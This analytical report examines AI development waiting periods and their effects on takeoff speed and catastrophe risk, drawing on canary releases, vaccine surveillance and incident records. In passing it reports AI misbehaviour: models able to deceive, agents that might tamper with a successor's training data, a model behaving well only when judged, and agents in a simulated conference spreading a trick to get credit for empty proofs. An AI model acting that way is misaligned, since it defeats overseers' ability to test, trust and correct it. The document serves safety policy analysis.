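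The underlying forecast is less certain than the effect of the rule. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong contributor ronbodkin (2026), adapts the AI Futures Project's model to allow for research skills that are hard to teach an AI because success is hard to measure, such as judging whether a better score in an experiment means a more useful model. AI able to outperform top experts across the board arrives in February 2029 if that skill improves slowly, and in June 2027 if it improves as fast as the original model assumes for research judgement. This one disputed assumption moves the date by 20 months, several times as much as a 60-day wait does.

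### Why research continues during the wait

Under the proposed rule, a company that finishes a new model can continue its research with the best model that has already completed its wait, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

Suppose research would go 50% faster with the new model than with the old one. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much as they would have done in 40 days with the new one, so the company loses 20 days of research. If the new model made research only 10% faster, the company would lose between five and six days.

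The loss recurs with each new model, so a 60-day wait can postpone a distant milestone by more than 60 days. If six models in a row were each 50% faster than the last, a 60-day wait for each would delay progress by 120 days in total. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate, multiplies six future generations by 14 days to get 84 days of extra time. He assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that all progress stops during each wait. If research continued on the previous model and each new one were 50% faster, six waits of 14 days would gain 28 days.

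A wait also has more effect when the loop is running faster. Let researchers always use a model that is exactly one wait old, and let the speed of research be proportional to that model's ability. If ability would grow at rate g with no wait, the wait slows its growth by the factor k that solves

k × ln k = g × length of wait

This is because k is also the ratio of the newest model's ability to that of the model in use. If the newest model is twice as good, research runs at half the speed it would with that model.

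| Time for ability to double with no wait | k with a 14-day wait | k with a 60-day wait | k with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| 30 days | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.39 |

These doubling times are invented, but they help explain why Amodei, quoted by Gould and Bostock, calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor by absorbing the particles that sustain it. Similarly, a 60-day wait would halve the speed of a very fast loop, though it would hardly affect a slow one.

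A company that wanted to slow down immediately would need more than a waiting period. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and romeo (2026) compare waiting periods with a cap on the share of a company's computing power that may go into making models more capable. They find the cap about as good or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research at once and the waiting period has more lasting benefits.

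Real research depends on more than the quality of the AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (not the Gans of the previous section), describes a scenario in which research becomes 28 times as fast over the takeoff. Better models make it ten times as fast, and more computing power accounts for the rest. Requiring researchers to use models from 21 months earlier delays progress by at most 12 months, which is much less delay per day of waiting than in Gould and Bostock's simulation. The two scenarios differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the delay clearly isn't always twice as long as the wait.

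The delay in pretraining has a much smaller effect. According to Lifland, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during those six weeks, so the training run can use better methods when it starts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can give up a good part of its commercial lead without delaying dangerous AI by much. Anthropic's security staff also get six more weeks to protect the weights before the new model exists.

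### How long people have to observe each model

The 126 days in Gould and Bostock's title are how much later superintelligence arrives, not the time available to study each model. Each model waits 60 days between the end of its training and its first use in building a successor. If testers find a fault on day 50, the company has ten days left to decide what to do. Detecting a fault and responding to it must therefore take no more than 60 days in total, however far off superintelligence is.

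Finding the fault later is worse because by then the model may have written code or prepared training data for its successor, and the company would have to examine that work too.

Even with 60 days of testing, a model may not get the testing team's full attention. If a company finished a new model every 20 days, three would be waiting at any time, and a team of fixed size could give each only a third of its effort. Shorter intervals between models would reduce that share further, and the proposal doesn't limit how many models a company may train.

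Testers also fall behind the newest model. In the simplified calculation above, ability that doubled every 30 days would double every 60 under a 60-day wait. By the time testers finished with a model, the company would have trained another that was twice as capable. A 90-day wait would slow growth further but widen the gap to a factor of 2.39. The company can't yet use the newest model for capability research, so the model's untested faults can't affect a successor that way. But thieves could steal the model, and a regulator who relied on completed tests would underestimate what the company had.

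### Which faults appear in 14, 60 or 90 days

Under Wang's proposal, a developer would file a digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor and could use that model only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out in a short period. Her examples are faults involving swarms of agents, long tasks and memory.

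Such faults depend on time differently from rare errors. The table below gives the chance of seeing each of four invented faults at least once. The calculation optimistically assumes that testers would recognise each fault as soon as it occurred.

| Invented fault | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request in 10,000, with 1,000 test requests a day | 75% | 99.8% | nearly certain |
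| One request in a million, with 1,000 test requests a day | 1.4% | 6% | 9% |
| One request in a million, with a million requests a day | nearly certain | nearly certain | nearly certain |
| An agent goes wrong after 45 days on one task | none | certain, with 15 days left to respond | certain, with 45 days left to respond |

Extending the test from 14 days to 90 barely helps to detect the second fault, while sending a thousand times as many requests would reveal it almost at once. More requests don't help with the agent on a long task, because even a thousand agents tested for 14 days each would all stop a month too soon. Anthropic's trial could therefore catch errors that are common or easy to provoke, but it can't catch any that take more than two weeks of continuous work to appear.

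Testing swarms can also use up part of the waiting period, because testers may need to set up hundreds of agents, shared tools and a realistic task before any problem appears. They could prepare the tests beforehand on an older model, but only for faults they have thought of.

Anthropic's experience suggests that 14 days may be short even for common faults. In the Claude Code episode described earlier, the company took about a month to trace users' complaints to their causes. An investigation of that length would fit within a 60-day wait if the complaints came in the first few weeks. But users noticed those faults in ordinary use, which doesn't happen during a private wait.

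### Risk per month and risk per step

Observation time has a price if a powerful model is dangerous merely because it exists. Gan's model, as an earlier section explained, separates the hazard that builds up with time from the hazard that comes with each gain in capability. Gan calls them state hazard and step hazard. The catastrophe in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and safety research reduces both hazards by the same proportion:

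monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × progress that month) × e^(−safety knowledge)

If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose a company has ten steps left and takes one a month. State hazard is 0.01 a month and step hazard is 0.01 a step. At full speed, the ten months add 0.10 and the ten steps add another 0.10, for an 18% chance of catastrophe. At half speed, the same ten steps take 20 months, so the state hazard doubles to 0.20, the step hazard stays at 0.10, and the chance rises to 26%. The slower path is safer only if safety research in the added time cuts the total hazard by more than a third. If it cuts the hazard in half, the chance falls to 14%.

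Gan then builds a scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgements. It covers the transition from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

Under the safest policy for which Gan gives a figure, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path 12 months late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

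This result depends on how productive safety research is. In the scenario, a month of research using the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose that figure to match another of the AI Futures Project's guesses, that strict safety rules would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. The 8% result assumes that research is 0.69 times as productive as that, the lowest level at which the policy can hold the monthly hazard below a ceiling of about 0.05 without delaying any milestone by more than a year.

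If safety research runs at less than 0.57 times the assumed speed, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month deadline. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the total is at least about 17 months. The 30 months available are enough if research is somewhat slower than assumed, but not if it runs at half the assumed speed.

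The comparison of 8% with 75% slightly understates the benefit within the scenario, because the 75% assumes full productivity, and full speed would be even more dangerous at a productivity of 0.69. However, customers receive nothing for 30 months under the policy, which reduces the value of the company's services over five years by 13%. If safety research were as productive as the original fit assumes, a version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce that value by about 4%.

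All these numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's opinions about the future. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. Rescaling the scenario to those lower risks leaves the required productivity unchanged, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

Amodei's waiting period would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than Gan's policy, because it doesn't move any computing power into safety research. In the same scenario, a 126-day pause at the start, with safety research at its usual level, gives about a 62% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% without a pause and 8% under Gan's policy.

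Even 62% is generous, since the pause comes when models are weakest. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard is 0.002 a month at the beginning and about 0.6 a month just before the end, when a month of waiting would carry a risk of roughly 45%. Lifland's medians suggest that much of the delay from a waiting period would come late, with about two months of delay before AI research is fully automated and another one and a half to three months after. How much risk this adds depends on what companies do with the models during the wait. A model that a few testers run in isolation should be less dangerous than one used throughout the company.

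### How much time would be enough

Amodei argues for a modest slowdown because people can now use the time. In his September essay, he says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to deceive and to attack computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

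The November essay rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that people can build it safely. Coordination among companies matters because it would let them slow down without losing ground to one another. This may be why Anthropic is waiting only 14 days while proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

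Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would not gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In their results, the first 14 days of waiting gain 37 days, and the next 46 gain another 89. If further days gained as much as those 46, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The wait would probably need to be longer, because each added day seems to gain less than the one before.

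Six months is also one of the stopgaps that Westover (2026) suggests in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, another post from the AI Futures Project. Westover criticises plans that let development continue until auditors judge the next model too dangerous, comparing them to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects.

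The arithmetic of exponentially growing damage supports this. Suppose AI ability doubles every 30 days, auditors need 30 days to recognise that a model is too dangerous, and the company needs 30 more to stop. Ability would double twice in that time, so auditors would have to start raising the alarm when a model had a quarter of the dangerous level of ability and might show no sign of danger. Westover adds that thieves could steal a company's methods even if the company never used a dangerous model, and that other governments are more likely to trust a country that has already slowed down than one that promises to stop later.

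Lifland wants to go further than a waiting period. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If that fails, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing to China.

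The dispute is mostly about how much time safety research needs and how close rivals are. If alignment needs a year or two of work on current models, a series of moderate delays could provide much of that time. If it needs a decade, 126 days makes little difference except as practice in slowing down, which Lifland counts as a benefit of the 14-day trial. Competition from a rival country limits both plans. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A 126-day delay fits within that lead, but a year-long delay would use it up.

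### Whether the public should use the model during the wait

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) supports the waiting period but wants to add the condition that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects this to help companies find and fix alignment faults, to show people and governments what AI can do, and to stop one company from secretly gaining too much power.

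The rows on a one-in-a-million fault in the earlier table show why public use might reveal more faults than a private wait of the same length. Public use is more varied because millions of people try things that no tester would think of, and some give agents long tasks in messy surroundings.

Patel's main argument is that building a successor is the most dangerous thing a company can do with a model. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, explains that, on this argument, a company should take the smaller risk first and, if even that seems unsafe, not take the larger one.

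Companies now often use new models internally before releasing them to the public. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post argues that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand and react to AI. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a rule much like Patel's, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research.

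The strength of the argument depends on the kind of danger. A few members of the public might try to build a weapon with a model, but an employee using it to improve training code isn't trying to do that. A model can be too dangerous to release because of what criminals would do with it, even if it would never act against its developers. Patel is right that weak monitoring is worrying both in research and in public use, but a model unfit for the public isn't necessarily unfit for research.

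Public use of a model causes harm as well as revealing it. If a million people a day make one request each and one answer in a million is dangerous, 60 dangerous answers reach the public in 60 days unless someone intervenes. If the fault is bad financial advice and the company corrects it within ten days, about ten people are affected and the company can compensate them. If the model gives a capable person usable instructions for a biological weapon, a single answer may cause harm that finding the fault quickly can't undo. Public use is therefore a better way to find faults when the harm they cause can be repaired.

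Patel says companies should build safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks before releasing a model. Public versions could also refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that rivals can't use them to catch up. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers help to rivals perhaps the greatest drawback of public release. On misuse, it concludes that holding a model back probably reduces the danger in the short term, has an unclear effect over the next few years and is probably harmful in the long run. Overall, it tentatively favours release.

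Patel's rule would also change companies' incentives. The 90 days start only on release, so a company in a race would have a strong reason to release early and skimp on safeguards. A regulator would have to approve the safeguards before the 90 days could start. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Under Patel's rule, none of those models could help to build a successor during the pause, so the rule would slow research much more than the 14-day wait does.

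Ninety days of public use might also miss some faults. Customers don't usually give a model control of a data centre or ask it to train another model, so a fault that appears only in that work would stay hidden. A capable enough model might also behave well in public because it recognised that people were judging it. Companies would still need to test models on research tasks in isolation, for long enough for the slowest faults they know of to appear. They could do this while the public used the same model for other things.

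## Evidence from staged releases, vaccine monitoring and agent experiments

Waiting periods for frontier AI models are too new to have a track record, but software engineers and vaccine regulators have much more experience with limiting early exposure and monitoring the results. Their successes and failures suggest that starting with a small group protects everyone else only if somebody measures that group separately and waits long enough before expanding it.

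### Canary releases

In a canary release, engineers give a new version of a program to a small share of users or requests for a limited time. The rest stay on the old version and serve as a comparison group. If the new version does clearly worse, the engineers withdraw it. The name comes from the canaries that miners once took underground because poisonous gas overcame the birds before it harmed people.

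Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's manual on running reliable services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. Sending it only 5% of traffic, instead of all of it, lowers the whole service's failure rate from 20% to 1%, which amounts to a slowdown factor of k = 20.

Diluting the failures also makes them harder to see. An overall error rate of 1% may look normal for a large service, but engineers who count errors separately for each version will see 20% for one and almost none for the other. Google warns against replacing the whole service and comparing results before and after, because usage changes so much over time, for instance between weekdays and weekends.

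In Google's simple model, engineers detect and withdraw a bad version about as quickly with a canary as after a full release. That assumption is reasonable for a busy service. If 1,000 requests arrive each second, a 5% canary receives 50 and fails 10 of them, so a program comparing the two versions has plenty of evidence within seconds.

But if a service receives only 10 requests an hour, the first failure after a full release comes after five requests on average, or half an hour. A 5% canary takes ten hours to receive five requests. One user sees an error in either case, so the canary prevents no harm before detection, although it still limits the harm while engineers respond.

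Engineers can gather more evidence about a new version without involving more users by sending it artificial requests, or by copying real requests to it and discarding its answers. Neither method is always safe or realistic. Google points out that artificial requests to a billing system might charge real customers, and that copied requests can distort the results if the old and new versions share stored data.

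### Error budgets

An error budget is the number of failures that a service may have in a given period, which makes it the closest equivalent in software to the tolerance D*. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the budget is 0.1% of that month's requests. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service-level objectives, the targets themselves) expresses the speed of the loss as a "burn rate". A burn rate of 1 uses up the budget in exactly 30 days. At 14.4 times that rate, one hour uses

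14.4 × 1 hour / 720 hours = 2% of the budget

Google recommends alerting an engineer immediately at this point. At this rate, the budget would run out after 50 hours, so the engineer has 49 left. Google also recommends an immediate alert when 5% of the budget is used in six hours, but only an ordinary work ticket when 10% is used in three days. The urgency of the response therefore depends on the damage rate.

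Sometimes a failure does its damage too quickly for anyone to respond. A service with a target of 99.999% uses up its monthly error budget in 26 seconds if it fails completely, which is shorter than the interval between readings in many monitoring systems. If the engineers first release a change to only 1% of users, the damage accumulates 100 times more slowly (k = 100). The same failure then takes 43 minutes to use up the budget, which gives them a workable amount of time to respond.

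A staged release may not reduce the damage done before detection if alerts cover only the service as a whole. The table applies Google's recommended alert thresholds to a service with a 99.9% target and steady traffic, in which the new version fails every request.

| Who receives the new version | How engineers count errors | Time to first alert | Budget used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Across the whole service | 52 seconds | 2% |
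| 1% of users | Across the whole service | 3.6 hours | 5% |
| 1% of users | Separately for the new version | 52 seconds or less | 0.02% or less |

In the second row, the overall burn rate is 10, so the one-hour alert never goes off. The six-hour alert does, but by then the canary has used two and a half times as much of the budget as the full release had used when its alert went off. If withdrawal takes ten minutes, the canary still does less harm overall, because the full release would use another 23% of the budget in that time and the canary would use only another 0.2%. Counting the canary separately keeps nearly all the protection the small group was meant to provide.

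### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update that made computers crash, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 devices for each minute the update was available.

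CrowdStrike released its main software in stages. Its own employees received each version first, then early adopters, then other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty file was a different kind of update, which told the software what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike designed these updates to keep pace with new attacks and did not stage them, so its staged releases did not stop this fault.

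A staged release would have suited this fault well, because a crash is immediate and hard to miss. If 0.1% of the affected machines had received the file first, and the company had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 8,500 machines would have crashed. But other customers would have waited an hour or two longer for protection against new attacks.

The quick withdrawal didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to be online again. Microsoft published instructions for manual repair and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. A smaller first group would also have made recovery faster, because a limited number of people can repair 8,500 computers much faster than 8.5 million.

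Earlier releases had given false reassurance. The definition of this type of file had 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. CrowdStrike sent out one such file in March and three more in April without trouble. Those files accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to read it. One of the July additions required a particular value there, and Windows crashed when the software looked for the missing 21st value.

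The company's 12 automated test cases had also accepted any value in that field. So however many computers had run the earlier files, none had been exposed to this fault. A long safe record is evidence only about the conditions people have tried. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files, with time to collect data before each step, and now tests every field with a specific value.

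### A fault in less than 1% of requests

A slightly worse answer from a chatbot is much harder to notice than a crash. One of the three faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 was in effect an unintended canary release of almost ideal size. A routing error that began on 5 August at first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ reports.

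Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the increase began on 29 August and the fault ended on 4 September. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the fault began, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

An example shows why the routing fault was hard to notice when it affected 0.8% of requests. Suppose users consider 5% of answers poor when requests are routed correctly and 25% when they are misrouted. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall share of poor answers from 5% to 5.16%, and misrouting 16% would raise it to 8.2%. If the engineers had known which requests were misrouted, they would have seen 25% poor answers in that group and 5% in the rest on both dates.

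In a planned canary release, engineers know which requests received the change. Here the rerouting was accidental, so nobody had set up that comparison. The small share of requests affected limited the harm but also provided little usable evidence. If traffic was steady, the first 24 days affected about as many requests as 29 hours at the peak rate would have.

Two other faults then made the problem harder to diagnose. One corrupted answers from several Claude models at times between 25 August and 2 September, and the other affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. They produced different symptoms on different types of hardware. Complaints about all three faults arrived together, so it would be wrong to attribute the eventual investigation entirely to the larger routing fault.

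Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's explanation quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Looser rules might have shortened the investigation, but they would have reduced every user's privacy. Inviting users to submit examples is a less intrusive way to get the same evidence, and according to the incident log, detailed user reports helped isolate the faults.

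A fault in a small share of requests can also affect many people. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. If messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 of them would have had a 30% chance of this even at the initial rate of 0.8%. An operator can reduce the number of people affected by assigning a new version to a fixed group of users instead of to random requests. Each affected user can then also notice a pattern of poor answers more easily.

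Anthropic's faults in spring 2026 show that the first group to use a change can be unrepresentative. Some employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the public, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce a fault that cleared Claude's earlier reasoning. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop in performance only when it ran broader tests after release. It has since promised to have staff use the public version more, to release changes gradually and to add "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more people.

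### Why vaccine monitors count doses

Vaccine researchers face much rarer harms than a canary release usually looks for. The rule of three, mentioned earlier, gives the largest risk that remains plausible when nobody in a trial suffers a particular harm. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

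The formula does not include the trial's date or speed. If there is one case, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule is less useful when the same illness also occurs without the vaccine. RotaShield, the first vaccine licensed in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, is an example. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a safety review, explains that RotaShield's trials were not designed to assess intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. A few vaccinated infants developed it, but there was no statistically significant increase in cases.

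The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reported five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600 who received a placebo. At the placebo group's rate, 10,000 infants would have had about two cases, so the excess might have been due to the vaccine or to chance.

Regulators licensed RotaShield in August 1998, listed intussusception as a possible side effect and asked doctors to report cases. The CDC estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by the beginning of June 1999. In July, the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine's use based on 15 reports of intussusception. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

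The number of reports alone would not have justified suspension. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and the CDC calculated that 14 to 16 would have done so by chance. But doctors do not report every case, so the true number was probably higher. Most of the reported cases also followed the first of the three doses, which chance would not explain. A later national study found that the risk rose between three and 14 days after vaccination. The usual estimate of the extra risk is about one case per 10,000 infants.

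### Sequential surveillance

Researchers now often check for such an increase every week while a vaccination programme is under way, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent checks had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Weekly totals overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it would still be well above 5%. Sequential methods set a stricter threshold to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole programme at the chosen level.

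One such method, which the statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed for drug and vaccine safety, works as follows:

1. Count the cases, c, that occur within a set number of days after a dose.
2. Estimate the number, E, that would have occurred after the same number of doses if the vaccine were harmless.
3. If c is larger than E, calculate the score c × ln(c/E) − (c − E).
4. Raise an alarm when the score passes the threshold.

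Suppose an illness normally affects one person in 100,000 during the days after a dose. If the checks continue for a million doses, when ten cases would be expected by chance, a threshold of about 3.5 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The table gives rough averages and ignores the time between a dose and the illness.

| Effect of the vaccine on the risk | Doses before the alarm | Cases caused by the vaccine | Time at 10,000 doses a day | Time at 5,000 doses a day |
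|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 906,000 | 9 | 91 days | 181 days |
| Triples it | 270,000 | 5 | 27 days | 54 days |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25,000 | 2 | 2.5 days | 5 days |

Halving the speed of vaccination doubles the time before the alarm but doesn't change how many injuries occur before it. The health authority in an earlier section did worse at half speed because it counted every hospital admission, whereas vaccine monitors count only illnesses that follow a dose.

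The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine shows how this works when the harm is very rare. American clinics began giving it in early March 2021. On 13 April, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration recommended a pause. By then, clinics had given more than 6.8 million doses, and six women had developed blood clots in the veins of the brain along with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Their symptoms had begun six to 13 days after vaccination.

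Six cases were enough to signal a problem here because this combination of symptoms is extremely rare in people who have not had the vaccine. By contrast, the 12 cases in the week after a RotaShield dose were no more than chance would produce. At a rate of six cases in 6.8 million doses, it takes about 3.4 million doses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At its average pace, the American programme gave that many doses in about three weeks. At a tenth of the speed, it would have taken about seven months and exposed just as many people to the vaccine, while leaving millions of others unprotected against COVID-19 for longer.

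The agencies lifted the pause after ten days, when they had confirmed 15 cases among nearly eight million doses. Some of the additional cases were illnesses that were still developing, or that the agencies had not yet heard about, when the pause began. The cases known at the time of a stop are therefore likely to be only part of the damage.

### Closer observation of a limited group

Better observation can reveal a harm after fewer injuries. Researchers tested a later rotavirus vaccine in a trial of about 70,000 infants, half of whom received the vaccine. If there were no background cases, 35,000 vaccinated infants would be just enough to rule out a risk of one in 10,000, the estimated risk from RotaShield.

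The researchers telephoned or visited families on days 7, 14 and 42 after each dose instead of relying on parents or doctors to volunteer reports. They also asked clinics to report any case to the company within 24 hours. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, an account of the trial's safety monitoring, adds that the plan included repeated reviews of the data and the option of stopping early. Together, these measures address both detection delay and response time. They are also expensive, since the trial lasted four years.

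India introduced its own rotavirus vaccine, ROTAVAC, in stages, with four states in 2016 and five more in 2017. The vaccine's trial had found no increase in intussusception but was too small to detect a slight one. During the rollout, researchers monitored cases at 28 hospitals. *Safety monitoring of ROTAVAC vaccine and etiological investigation of intussusception in India* describes their main method, which compares the days soon after a dose with other periods in the same child's life. Because the comparison is within each child, lasting differences between children, such as poverty or inherited illness, cannot produce a false result.

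A separate pilot covered about 494,000 first doses. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports the confirmed cases of intussusception in the three weeks after each dose: one after the first, two after the second and ten after the third. At RotaShield's estimated rate, the vaccine would have caused about 50 cases after the first dose alone. The pilot ruled out a danger of that size, unless the hospitals missed nearly all of the cases.

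The ten cases in the three weeks after the third dose are less worrying once age is taken into account. Intussusception is most common in the middle of the first year, and Indian infants usually receive the third dose at about 14 weeks. Another 77 cases occurred between the end of those three weeks and the first birthday, an average of six to seven every three weeks. Ten is not clearly above that rate, and the researchers found no clustering. A programme that compared only the three doses with one another might have stopped a useful vaccine unnecessarily.

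### Harms that a small trial can miss

A staged release can fail even with careful monitoring if the stages are too close together. Suppose a programme gives a vaccine to 1,000 people on the first day, 10,000 a week later and 100,000 a week after that. The vaccine injures 1% of them, but nobody falls ill until 14 days after the dose, and doctors need three more days to recognise the cause. By then 111,000 people have received it, and about 1,110 of them will be injured. If the programme waits three weeks between stages, doctors recognise the harm when only 1,000 people have received the vaccine, and about ten of them are injured.

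The first group is the same size in both programmes, so the difference in results comes from the longer interval. That interval needs to exceed the delay before the harm appears plus the time people take to recognise it and stop. Google similarly recommends that a canary for software that processes long jobs last at least as long as one whole job, because a one-hour canary would not show what happens at the end of a job that takes a day.

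Other harms appear only when most people use a product. Suppose a website receives 6,000 requests a second, and its database can write 10,000 records a second. The current version writes one record per request, and a new version writes two. The database writes 6,300 records a second when the new version gets 5% of the traffic and 9,000 when it gets half, so both stages look safe. When the share passes two-thirds, the database fails for users of both versions.

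Engineers could still have predicted this failure from the first stage by measuring the number of records per request and multiplying it by the full traffic. Counting errors alone would not have helped, because the first stage produced none. Google similarly recommends testing at busy times, because performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. It also warns that a canary can disrupt the comparison group when both rely on the same equipment. Both groups then get worse together, so comparing them reveals little.

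Interaction among AI agents creates the same difficulty. Suppose one agent in 100 would discover a way to cheat at a shared task, and the others would then copy it. A test with five agents has about a 5% chance of including such an agent, while a test with 100 has a 63% chance. Testing 20 separate groups of five would also give a 63% chance, but it would not show how the cheating spreads through a large group.

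Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a hundred agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference. A trick for getting credit for empty proofs spread among the agents, and the contest collapsed within about half an hour. Other agents had complained, but people read the complaints only afterwards. The case is useful because those complaints would have warned a human reader before the collapse, although the timing may be very different for other agents or tasks.

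Slowing such agents down would also delay their complaints. Suppose that at full speed the first useful complaint came ten minutes after the trick appeared and 20 minutes before the collapse. An organiser who read complaints once an hour and needed half an hour to act could take up to 90 minutes to respond to it. To be sure of stopping the collapse, the organiser would have to run the agents at less than a quarter of their full speed (k = 4.5). An organiser who read complaints every five minutes and could act within ten would respond within 15 minutes, soon enough without slowing the agents.

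## How long fast incidents ran before anyone stopped them

Some fast failures in share trading, computer security and AI have left records precise enough to show how long people took to notice and stop them. In three of the cases below, a usable warning came before the harm began, but the people who could have acted on it didn't read it or didn't think it serious enough. Slowing the activity would not have corrected that mistake, but it could have reduced the harm.

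### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault made it trade hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had ordered, and it lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, sets out the sequence of events.

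Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. From 27 July, it installed new code on a few of these servers at a time. A technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Because of a later change, the old code would keep sending orders even after it had bought or sold enough. A new type of customer order would activate it, but the programme for those orders began only on 1 August. Installing the new code in stages therefore did not reveal the fault, because those orders had not yet started.

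The first signal came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of employees error messages mentioning the old code. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. They realised almost at once that something was wrong, but they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from because the account held trades from several sources. Technicians looked for the fault while the servers stayed connected to the market. The orders stopped after about 45 minutes. By then, 212 customer orders had produced over four million trades in 154 stocks.

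Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If its servers had run at a tenth of their speed and the staff had still needed 45 minutes to stop them, a proportional loss would have been $46 million. The loss might have been even smaller, because Knight's own trading moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%.

Slower trading would hardly have delayed recognition. At the average pace, the position passed the account's $2 million limit in about one second. At a tenth of that pace, it would have passed the limit in about eight seconds.

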